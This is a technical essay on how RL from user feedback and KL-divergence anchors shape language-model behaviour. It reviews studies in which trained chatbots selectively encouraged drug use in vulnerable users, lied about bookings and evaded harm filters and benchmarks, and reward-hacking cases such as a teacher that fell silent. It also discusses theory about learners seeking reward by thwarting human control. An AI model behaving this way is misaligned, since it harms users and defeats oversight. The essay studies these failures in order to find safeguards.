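Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model, labelled the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained on those labels. The settings covered 28 kinds of situation and about 128,000 openings, so no opening was repeated within a run.

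When every user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged theft, violence and drug use. The booking assistant lied that bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of travelling. Williams and colleagues had not expected this so quickly, because the training method explores only by random sampling and the starting model showed almost no problematic behaviour. They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

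They then made the therapy setting more realistic by limiting the share of "gameable" users, who can be led to give positive feedback to harmful replies. The chatbot received notes describing gameable users as gullible or dependent on it, and the others as independent. Gameable users gave high ratings to replies that affirmed the harmful plan, and the others to replies that opposed it. With only 2 percent of users gameable, the model learned to encourage harm in conversations with them and to behave appropriately with everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller shares.

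One comparison used a model trained with 10 percent gameable users. A man who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would get him through the working week. The model told him to take the dose when his notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, but encouraged him to stay clean when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress. His message and the rest of his notes were identical.

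The cue can be unrelated to vulnerability. In another run, half the users were gameable, and the only difference between the groups was that gameable users preferred red and the others preferred blue. The model learned to use colour preference faster than it had learned to use notes about gullibility. In a version where both groups opened the conversation identically, the model had to work out the user's type as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

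The harm to gameable users hardly varied with their share of the population. A post also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that the absolute number of examples matters more than the percentage. This fits the objective, in which a group's share cancels out, so the share matters only if it leaves the model with too few examples of the group to learn from. On a service with a million conversations a day, a group that makes up one in 10,000 users still supplies about a hundred.

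Williams and colleagues ran two standard benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity, and the model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no differently from the original. These benchmarks average over prompts that lack the cue, so they missed the change in behaviour, as an average KL divergence can.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour did little. Adding general safety data, up to 75 percent of the training mix, improved benchmark scores but barely reduced harm to users. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful helped more in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the model switched from lying to subtly discouraging users from booking. In the therapy setting, the filter eventually removed almost all conversations, yet the model still learned extreme behaviour from the borderline ones that passed. A learner can therefore move through milder responses, each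 rewarded somewhat more than the last, until it reaches one that the reference almost never gives.

The experiments are good evidence that training can find and exploit a small group of users, but weaker evidence of how often it would do so in a deployed product. Williams and colleagues wrote the gameable users' preferences into the simulator, a language model judged most of the harm, and the simulated booking tool failed every time, which a real one would not. They concede that some of this is unrealistic but argue that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real users give feedback like the gameable users'. They also cite a concurrent user study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the raters.

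### How much of an anchor those models had

The training method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*. It learns from single responses marked good or bad, where most methods need pairs of responses to compare. KTO does involve a reference model. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) writes its objective, apart from a weighting factor, as the average of

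σ( w · [ β · log(π/π_ref) − β · KL ] ),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, w is +1 for a liked response and −1 for a disliked one, π_ref is the reference model, and KL is the divergence of the learning policy from it, averaged over all prompts in the dataset.

The KL term in this formula is a baseline, not a penalty. A larger divergence lowers the score of liked responses and raises the score of disliked ones, so the two effects oppose each other. Trainers also estimate the term crudely, using mismatched outputs within a training batch, according to *SLIME* (2026). The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library warns that small batches make the estimate poor. Such an estimate is unlikely to reflect a change that affects 2 percent of users.

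The other restraint in KTO is the flattening of the logistic function, which weakens the push toward a liked response as its density ratio grows. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that β in practice has a similar effect to the coefficient that controls drift from the reference in related methods. Williams and colleagues set β to 0.1 for most runs. At that value, with the baseline at zero, a response that has become a thousand times as likely as it is under the reference still gets 89 percent of the original push.

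Their pseudocode contains no separate KL penalty or budget, and neither the pseudocode nor the list of settings specifies the reference model. If the reference was the model from the previous round, it moved with the learner and did not limit total drift. If it was the original model, it constrained the learner only weakly. The experiment therefore shows how user feedback changes a weakly constrained model. A strong penalty toward a fixed, vetted checkpoint remains untested in this setting.

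The closed form gives a rough idea of what such a penalty would have done. Suppose the vetted model encourages a vulnerable user's drug use once in a million replies, and that this reply scores 5 points more than an honest one on the 10-point scale. Encouragement becomes the more likely reply once β falls below 5/13.8, or about 0.36, so a stronger penalty would keep the honest reply more likely. But if training makes encouragement certain for the 2 percent of users who are gameable, this adds only 0.28 nats to the average divergence across all users, far below the targets that Ziegler and colleagues set.

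### Budgets small enough to keep a rare act rare

A small enough KL budget limits rare acts. The inequality KL ≥ d(q, p) also holds for averages over prompts, where p and q are the overall rates, so a budget K caps q at the value where d(q, p) = K. The table gives this cap for two base rates. Each budget applies to a whole response.

| KL budget (nats per response) | Highest rate of an act the reference does once in a million responses | Highest rate of an act the reference does once in a billion responses |
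|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 17 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 640 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 84,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 in 370,000 | 1 in 4.4 million |

When the KL budget K is large, the act's base rate p under the reference policy has little effect on how often the learned policy can take it, because p enters the bound only through a logarithm. At K = 1 nat, making the act a thousand times rarer under the reference lowers the maximum rate by less than half. Protection therefore depends mainly on the budget, which has to be about as small as p. When K equals p, the learned policy can take the act at most about 2.7 times as often as the reference does.

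So a developer can keep a one-in-a-million act close to that rate only with a budget of about a millionth of a nat. Even a budget of 0.0001 nats leaves little room for learning, since by Pinsker's inequality it prevents the share of any behaviour from changing by more than 0.7 percentage points. A budget that small is also hard to verify. Under the same normal approximation as before, estimating a divergence of 0.0001 nats to within half its value takes about 80,000 sampled responses, and these would still miss most acts on rare prompts.

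The KL budget should be stricter when the harm is worse. If the act makes a user lose an hour of work, one case in 27,000 responses may be tolerable. But if the act can kill someone, the same rate would allow up to 37 cases a day in a service that gives a million responses a day.

### Capping the density ratio

A limit on the largest density ratio protects directly against rare harm. The best-known proposal of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor devised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer takes a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a human might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction f (usually called q). A 0.01-quantilizer chooses from the best 1 percent, in proportion to how likely the trusted distribution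 makes each action.

The policy's formula is short. For a response y in the top fraction,

π(y) = π₀(y)/f,

and π(y) = 0 for all others. A tie at the threshold needs a rule of its own. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a version that divides the remaining probability among the tied outcomes in proportion to their base probabilities. In every case π(y) is at most π₀(y)/f.

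Now let c(y) be the harm that response y does, with c(y) never negative. The expected harm is

Σ π(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/f) · Σ π₀(y) · c(y).

The learning policy's expected harm is therefore at most 1/f times the reference policy's, which is 10 times for f = 0.1 and 100 times for f = 0.01. This bound holds for any reward and any set of harmful responses, including kinds of harm the designers never thought of.

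The cap is also necessary for a guarantee this general. If any response had a density ratio above 1/f, all the harm might lie in that response, and the expected harm would exceed the limit. The quantilizer has the highest proxy reward of any policy that respects the cap, because it gives the best-rated responses as much probability as the cap permits until all the probability is assigned. MIRI reports Taylor's result that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this guarantee.

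A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the reference, and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million act to at most one in 10,000. A policy constrained only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats can raise it to 38 percent. If the 4.6-nat limit applies to the Rényi divergence of order 2 instead, the maximum is 1 percent.

A quantilizer's guarantee is only as good as its trusted distribution, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where such a distribution would come from. It compares choosing an action to picking an apple from a heap that contains a rotten one. A random pick carries little risk, but someone searching for an extreme may be certain to pick the rotten apple. If the reference does harm once in a thousand responses, a 0.01-quantilizer may do it once in ten. *When to use quantilization* defends relying on a trusted distribution by arguing that people may leave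 some failures out of a reward, but ought not to leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. A reference that imitates a trusted source may also give harmful responses more probability than the source would.

Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The density ratio of a whole conversation is the product of the ratios of its replies, so ten replies from a 0.1-quantilizer allow a factor of 10¹⁰, which is no protection. Updates compound in the same way if the reference moves with the learner, and twenty updates at f = 0.5 allow a factor of about a million. The cap therefore has to apply to whole episodes and be measured against a fixed reference.

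Another difficulty is how to train a quantilizer, which is an open problem according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization. Best-of-n sampling from the frozen reference needs no such training. It can return a response y only if y is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n · π₀(y), so the density ratio to the reference never exceeds n.

This suggests that a developer could freeze the vetted model after release and keep learning by updating only the scorer that chooses among n of its responses. The system would never give a response more than n times as often as the vetted model does, so expected harm per reply stays within n times the vetted model's, however badly the feedback corrupts the scorer. The same limit applies to good responses. With n = 100, a correct repair that the model finds once in a thousand attempts would reach at most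 one reply in ten. Every reply also takes n times the computation.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limits on the amount of optimization are unlikely to be cost-effective, because they restrict the agent's planning and execution uniformly. According to the paper, the intuition behind such limits is that reward hacking takes more optimization to discover than the desired behaviour does. The user-feedback experiments give reason to doubt this for live feedback, since harmful replies emerged within a few rounds of a simple method. The harm bound does not depend on this intuition, but a cap is more worthwhile when the intuition is true.

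A developer could also enforce a cap on a trained model when it replies. The system generates a response with the learning model, computes its density ratio relative to the vetted model, and, if the ratio exceeds C, discards the response and uses one from the vetted model instead. The final probability of any response is then at most (C + 1) · π₀(y), because the learning model contributes at most C · π₀(y) and the fallback at most π₀(y). This requires a second model to score every response, and users have to wait for the full response before seeing any of it.

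### Limits on each prompt and extra weight on some of them

A weaker remedy keeps the KL divergence but limits it on every prompt instead of on average, so a policy cannot concentrate its divergence on a small group of users. An average budget of 0.3 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million reply certain for 2 percent of users. With a limit of 0.3 nats on each prompt, the same reply can make up at most 3.2 percent of responses to any user.

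That is much better for the targeted users, but 3.2 percent is still 32,000 times the original rate, and the limit allows that rate for everyone else too. A per-prompt limit stops targeting but doesn't keep rare behaviour rare. It is also harder to enforce, because it must hold on every prompt, including ones nobody has written yet, while training checks the divergence only on prompts in the batch. Trainers can approximate it by penalizing the largest divergences in each batch most heavily, but this makes training noisier because single responses then determine the size of the penalty.

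The developer can restrict the model more tightly where the harm would be by multiplying β by a factor on high-stakes prompts, such as those about medication, self-harm or irreversible commands. In the earlier example, where encouraging drug use earns 5 extra points, a model trained with β = 0.3 gives the harmful reply about 95 percent of the time. A factor of 10 on such prompts raises β to 3, and the harmful reply then occurs about five times in a million. The developer should also add more of these prompts to the training batches, so that the measured divergence covers them.

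Raising β on high-stakes prompts slows learning where good answers may matter most. If a better reply earns 1 extra point of reward, its odds rise by a factor of 28 with β = 0.3 but only 1.4 with β = 3. Someone also has to decide which prompts count as high-stakes. A classifier could easily find conversations about drugs, but neither a failed hotel booking nor a user's fondness for red looks dangerous.

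Information from outside the reward seems necessary. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, for pass-or-fail rewards, no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted responses without losing correct ones. The result also covers regularization, because regularization uses only the policy and the reward. A list of high-stakes prompts isn't enough by itself to avoid this limit, because it doesn't label individual responses. But the developer can use the list to decide where to direct human review, and the reviewers' judgments can supply the missing labels.

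## A reference policy that only imitates the trusted one

A KL penalty is reassuring only if the reference policy behaves well. The trusted policy is how careful people would act, but in most language models the reference only approximates it. The reference is often a base model, a network trained to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the gap between the two policies makes the penalty unreliable for controlling an advanced learner. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version.

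### Close to the imitation, far from the original

Let τ be the trusted policy, π₀ the base model that imitates it, and π the learner. Cohen and colleagues use coins to illustrate how π can match π₀ and still be far from τ. Suppose the trusted coin never lands heads, while the base model's coin and the learner's coin each land heads one time in a hundred. The imitation is good by the usual measure, since KL(τ ‖ π₀) is only 0.01 nats, and KL(π ‖ π₀) is zero because the learner matches the base model exactly. Yet KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite, because the learner's coin sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does. It would still be infinite if the two coins landed heads only once in a trillion flips.

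Training a model to predict people's actions minimizes KL(τ ‖ π₀), which only lightly penalizes the model for giving probability to acts that people never perform. If those acts have a total probability of one in a million, they add a millionth of a nat per action to the divergence. A learner allowed to diverge from π₀ by 13.8 nats can then perform one of those acts with certainty.

### What a Bayesian imitator leaves open

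Cohen and colleagues argue that a very good imitator puts its leftover probability on simple behaviour in particular, and they prove this for an idealized imitator. That would be more dangerous than putting it on random acts, since few random acts earn high reward.

A Bayesian imitator keeps a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator acts. Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight and assigns a probability to every possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. After observing each action, the imitator multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

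Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, in which every program that can generate such predictions is a hypothesis. A program of n bits has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program 10 bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The description length K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A list of 500 arbitrary files has a much longer description than "every file".

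Suppose the imitator has watched people maintain a file system, and they always asked before deleting anything. One hypothesis is that they always ask. Another is that they ask until the first file dated 2030 appears, then delete without asking. If the program for the second hypothesis is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. Both hypotheses fit every record from before 2030 equally well, so no amount of such data changes the ratio of their weights. When the first file dated 2030 arrives, the imitator has to give unprompted deletion a probability of about one in a million, even if the people would never do it.

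If a learner acts on the hypothesis that the trusted policy deletes files without asking, it incurs a KL penalty of about 13.9 nats. The penalty applies only once, because the first unprompted deletion rules out the always-ask hypothesis, and the imitator then also assigns high probability to further deletions.

### The proof of the theorem

Theorem 1 extends this from one bad habit to reward-seeking in general. Let E be any event that first happens at the current step, and let v be any target below the highest expected reward achievable under the same Bayesian model's predictions of the world.

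For every hypothesis on the list, construct a twin. The twin behaves exactly like the original until E happens. After that, it searches for a policy with an expected reward above v and follows that policy. The twin needs some code that the original lacks, and its extra length is at most

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(v · P) + d bits.

K(E) is the code for recognizing the event, and K(U) is the code for computing the reward. P is the probability the model gave to the whole history so far, and the search uses v · P to tell when it has found a good enough policy. The constant d covers everything else, such as the search procedure and a few conditional statements.

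Each twin therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of its original's weight. Because the two make identical predictions until E happens, they still have that ratio when it does, and all the twins together hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. From then on, the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the density ratio is then at most Δ · log 2 for every sequence, and so is its average:

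KL(π ‖ π₀) < Δ · log 2 nats.

The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which makes its bound about twice as loose as the one the proof supports.

The bound covers the learner's whole remaining lifetime, whatever the environment does. If Δ were 100 bits, the switch would add at most 69 nats of KL divergence, or 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions. The learner can imitate the reference while it waits for a suitable event, which adds no KL divergence and saves its budget for later. Δ does not depend on the demonstrators' conduct, so the bound is the same however careful they were.

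A stricter divergence would not remove the problem. The proof bounds the density ratio on every sequence, not only on average, so the same policy has a Rényi divergence of at most Δ · log 2 at every order. The policy also satisfies any density-ratio cap set at 2^Δ or higher.

Cohen and colleagues find this alarming because they consider it fairly plausible that a capable agent acting in the real world could secure near-maximal reward permanently only by thwarting human control and setting its own reward signal. If so, a constraint that permits near-maximal reward would also permit this behavior.

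The theorem is hard to apply to a particular budget because the result depends on the size of Δ, and Cohen and colleagues call d small but do not calculate it. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a Δ of 14.4 bits, which is less than two characters of ordinary program text. No usual programming language could express a search for good policies in so few bits, so the theorem does not prove that 10 nats is too much. It does show that the KL divergence needed for the switch has an upper bound that does not rise with the number of actions the learner takes afterwards, so a budget that grows with the length of an episode will eventually exceed it.

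### More data and a different distance

More human data makes the imitator more accurate, but in the theorem it supports a larger budget mainly by increasing K(E). As the record grows, more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in a person's second month of life with the simplest new event in an adult's past month.

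Their Proposition 2 shows that this improvement is extremely slow. The description length of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the logarithm of time. For the proof, the event can simply be reaching a particular step number. Some very large numbers, such as ten to the power of a trillion, have very short descriptions, and there is always another such number ahead.

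The proposition does not specify when the event will happen, and it may be long after the learner has been retired. To support the practical claim, Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also showed that total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, works worse than KL divergence. With a total variation limit of 0.01, a learner can perform the highest-reward act one time in a hundred even if the reference never performs it. By their Theorem 2, the best policy under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that maximize expected reward, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. But under a KL budget, if the reference gives an act zero probability, the learner must too.

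### The teacher who stopped talking

To test whether real models behave like the idealized imitator, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, the teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The reference policy was also Mixtral, which had been trained to predict text but not to teach well.

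They first tried the usual KL penalty, with a constant coefficient for every token, but could not find a setting that worked. Once the agent discovered a rewarding enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when the penalty was strong enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They replaced it with a hard KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, the network output the fraction of its remaining budget to use, and the software mixed the network's distribution with Mixtral's so that the divergence equaled that amount. The budget rose from zero to its final value, 10 or 20 nats, during the first half of training.

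With 20 nats, the teacher learned to output empty lines. These tend to produce empty student lines, which the classifier treats as neutral and rewards with 0.5. Silent exchanges are short, so more of them fit into an episode. For example, if a real exchange took 26 tokens and earned 0.9, and a silent one took 8 tokens and earned 0.5, an episode would earn about 9 with real exchanges and 16 with silent ones.

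Most of the divergence came at the start. The agent used much of its budget to make the first few replies empty, and after that Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added very little divergence. The 20-nat agent also used some of its budget once to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more rewards. The 10-nat agent had too little budget to change the spacing and could not guarantee empty replies, but it used nearly all its budget to move toward silence, with moderate success.

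Cohen and colleagues asked another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it favoured the less optimized teacher, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Less optimized teacher, then more optimized | Judged the first "better" | Judged the first "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, then the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
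| Mixtral, then the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| The 10-nat agent, then the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others, which left six. Excluding it was fair, since they wanted to know what a successful optimizer does within the budget, but the 10-nat figures cover only the three runs in which optimization worked.

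### Total divergence and per-token divergence

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although a lower divergence per token might be expected to bring the teacher closer to Mixtral. A longer episode leaves more tokens after the switch, when staying silent adds almost no divergence.

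The agent with 20 nats of KL divergence over 512 tokens fell silent more reliably than the one with 10 nats over 256 tokens, although both average 0.039 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

The period over which to sum the divergence should depend on what the model can remember. In an ordinary chat product, the model starts each conversation afresh, so a learner has to diverge sharply from the reference policy each time it switches to odd behavior. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could make that switch once, record the new pattern in its notes, and continue it later with little further divergence. A separate limit for each session would not account for this carryover.

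### How well the experiment supports the theorem

Cohen and colleagues break their argument into four claims: (1) an imitator must give meaningful probability to acts that the demonstrator would never perform; (2) a reinforcement learner can exploit that probability; (3) policies that earn nearly maximal reward have short descriptions; and (4) a Bayesian imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour in new situations. They say the experiment supports all of these except the third. Silence is a simple policy and probably the best one for this reward, but being the best is not what makes it simple.

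The missing claim matters most for dangerous behaviour. The twin programs in the proof can run a search of any length, since Solomonoff induction places no limit on computing time. A language model produces each token with a fixed amount of computation and cannot contain a planner much stronger than itself. It may assign a low probability to every step of a clever plan, and then the learner would incur a large KL penalty at each step instead of once. The teacher found a pattern that Mixtral readily continues, but the experiment does not show whether a sophisticated plan would incur as small a penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both their base model and their training were too weak to test the theory directly. They expect the concern to grow as systems reason more carefully and open-mindedly, and so come closer to the ideal that Solomonoff induction represents.

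The evidence that the teacher moved away from human behaviour is also indirect. An agent within 10 nats of a process can always show a pattern that appears in one in 22,000 of that process's conversations, but not a rarer one. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with nothing in even one in 22,000 real conversations. They infer that the agent is more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training data, although it is within 10 nats of Mixtral. This is a guess, because no one counted such conversations in the data. Web text includes broken transcripts and blank templates, which could make empty lines more common there than in classrooms.

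The experiment also had no comparison in which the reference was itself trustworthy. The bound on single events implies that, even with a perfect reference, 20 nats would be enough for a learner to take with certainty an action that the reference takes once in 485 million times. So some of the damage may come from the large KL budget rather than from the difference between people and their imitator. Researchers could separate the two effects by treating one model as the trusted policy, training a second to imitate it, and comparing learners anchored to each. The result would also help to explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, which Cohen and colleagues attribute partly to simple behaviours of this kind.

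### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy that changes how the reference treats uncertainty. It comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which presents an imitator that does not act when its hypotheses disagree.

The imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

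Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses remain in the set. Under one, the demonstrator asks before deleting 90 percent of the time and deletes without asking 10 percent of the time. Under the other, the demonstrator always asks. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two and delete without asking 5 percent of the time. The pessimistic imitator asks the user 90 percent of the time, never deletes without asking, and refers the remaining 10 percent of cases to the demonstrator.

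The guarantee has two parts. If the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses and α is less than δ times its prior weight, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true demonstrator stays in the top set forever. While it does, the minimum can never exceed the true probability. Every density ratio measured against the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as the ratio measured against the demonstrator, so

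KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ τ).

A learner within 10 nats of this reference is therefore within 10 nats of the trusted policy. Any act that the demonstrator would never perform has probability zero under the reference, so no finite budget allows it. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". However, the budget applies only on average, so if the demonstrator does something harmful once in a million times, a learner with a budget of 10 nats can still do it often.

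The learner must also be able to decline to act. If the reference's action probabilities add up to 0.9, a policy that always acts has a divergence of at least 0.105 nats at that step. If they are all zero, any policy that acts has infinite divergence. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving unfinished sequences no reward, which encourages the learner to act whenever its budget allows, and having it consult people when the budget does not.

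Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rare. The sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite, with a limit of

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the true demonstrator's prior weight. The limit is very loose. With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, it is about 5 × 10¹⁹. In practice, the number of requests can be much smaller. In a simulated travel agency, an imitator chose restaurants for clients who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. It considered about half a million hypotheses, and over 20 runs of 32,768 steps it asked for help an average of 487 times, or in about 4 percent of the steps where a client needed a restaurant. No client left.

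That simulation had three clients and four yes-or-no features, and its list of hypotheses included the truth. The same authors say that the true demonstrator will often not be on any list a computer can handle, and that they have no general advice on setting α. For language models, nobody knows how to compute the top set or an adequate approximation of it. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of separately trained models may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis.

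### Replies and later work

The main objection is that the method restricts good behaviour along with bad. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter wrote that the plan works until someone wants the system to do something people could not do. Another replied that wherever we can extrapolate from past rewards, we can probably extrapolate from past behaviour too. The first side answered that rewards extend further, because people can recognize and reward a cure for malaria even if it involves steps none of them would have taken. Cohen and colleagues concede part of this, claiming only a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

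A more constructive comment in the same discussion compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The commenter suggested penalizing divergence at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation would have to look normal as well as each token, but noted that this needs testing. The silent teacher might fail such a test, because the summary "the teacher said nothing" is odd even though most of the tokens were likely. A reply to the forum question *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base* made a similar point, that the penalty keeps sentences natural but does little to restrain long-term aims, so a model could argue its way fluently to blatant reward hacking.

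Cohen's later work distinguishes imitation from optimization. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction and explain why they think each is mistaken. Their view is consistent with the theorem, because an imitator that gives a harmful act a one-in-a-million chance will rarely perform it. The danger comes from adding a learner that seeks out such acts.

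*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) turns the imitator's open-mindedness about new events into a safeguard. Its agent has no KL penalty and receives rewards between 0 and 1, but it thinks they could be as low as −L, where L is large. In familiar situations, experience has made such low rewards improbable. After a simple unprecedented event, the agent cannot rule them out, so its expected reward falls. If it falls to −1, a trusted mentor takes control. With L = 999, a 0.2 percent chance of permanent −L rewards is enough to trigger the handover.

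They prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for a constant C, the optimizing part of the agent never causes the event E before a mentor has. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the event's description, so the protection works best for catastrophes with short descriptions. The agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better. However, it treats good surprises like bad ones, it could build a successor without the safeguard, and it is not computable. They report no experiments.

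Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) offer something closer to a usable tool in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. Their algorithm takes several models and either returns an output or abstains, with a risk competitive with that of the safest ones. They note that a plain mixture is vulnerable to a single unsafe member. If one model out of ten gives a harmful response half the time and the others never do, a mixture gives it 5 percent of the time, while the median of the ten models' probabilities is zero. The method needs the safe models to overlap in what they produce. The experiments use synthetic distributions and image generation, so the method's value as an anchor for a language model that keeps learning is unknown.

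### When the anchor is the vetted checkpoint

A developer who updates a model after release can use the tested checkpoint itself as the reference. This removes the problem in the coin example, because the divergence is then measured from the trusted policy rather than from an approximation of it.

Theorem 1 still applies when the reference is a trusted checkpoint, because it concerns only the distance between the learner and its reference. A checkpoint that began as a predictor of human text may still tend to continue simple patterns in unfamiliar situations, and trusting it does not raise the KL penalty for those patterns. Training on human preferences before release may have made them much less likely. The teacher experiment cannot show whether it did, because its reference was a raw base model.

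Testing has limited power to detect the leftover probability. If testers sample 100,000 responses and see no unprompted deletion, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100,000 at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a learner could make deletion certain with a KL divergence of 10.4 nats from the reference. With 10 million clean samples, the required divergence rises only to 15 nats, since each tenfold increase in testing adds 2.3 nats. These figures assume that live use resembles the tests, but Cohen and colleagues expect the reference to be least reliable in new situations.

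The developer can compute a checkpoint's probability for any response, which is an advantage over anchoring a model to human behaviour. Testers could write out a destructive command in an unusual context, such as the middle of a very long session, and compute how likely the checkpoint is to produce it. From that probability they could calculate the KL divergence of a policy that is certain to produce the command. They would need to add up the probabilities of the different ways of doing the same damage, and the check would cover only the acts and contexts they had thought to write down.

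## Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

The usual KL penalty compares how likely the learning policy and the reference policy are to take each action, but it does not measure the actions' consequences. In a task with many steps, one unusual action can change the agent's situation for the rest of the episode, even if every later choice matches the reference exactly. This can happen even when the reference is the vetted checkpoint.

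### Where a policy spends its time

Suppose an agent looks after a company's server for 1,000 steps. At the first step it can switch off the automatic backups, and it cannot switch them back on later. The reference policy switches them off with probability 0.001. Learner A does so with probability 0.5 and otherwise behaves like the reference. Learner B treats the backups as the reference does but words its log entries slightly differently, which adds a divergence of 0.0028 nats at every step. Learner A diverges by 2.8 nats at the first step and not at all at the other 999, so its average is also 0.0028 nats per step.

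The two learners differ in how long they spend with the backups off. The share of time that a policy spends in each state is its occupancy measure. A finer version counts pairs of a state and an action, such as deleting a file while the backups are off:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s and aₜ = a} ].

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the measure sum to 1. A policy's average reward is the sum of μ_π(s, a) · R(s, a) over all state-action pairs, so the policy affects the reward only through its occupancy measure. The table weights all steps equally and describes the server's state only by whether the backups are on.

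| Measure | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence per step (nats) | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
| Total KL divergence over the episode (nats) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Share of steps with the backups off | 50% | 0.1% |
| KL divergence between state occupancy measures (nats) | 2.8 | 0 |

The total KL divergence over an episode is at least as large as the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, so a budget on the total also limits how far the occupancy measure can move. A budget on the average KL divergence per step does not provide this limit when episodes are long. The KL divergence between occupancy measures is a better measure than the total because it ignores harmless differences, such as learner B's wording.

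*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a case in which many small changes add up. A policy controlled insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy reward that favoured saving money on insulin. The policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy and stayed close to it in action probabilities, but the patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

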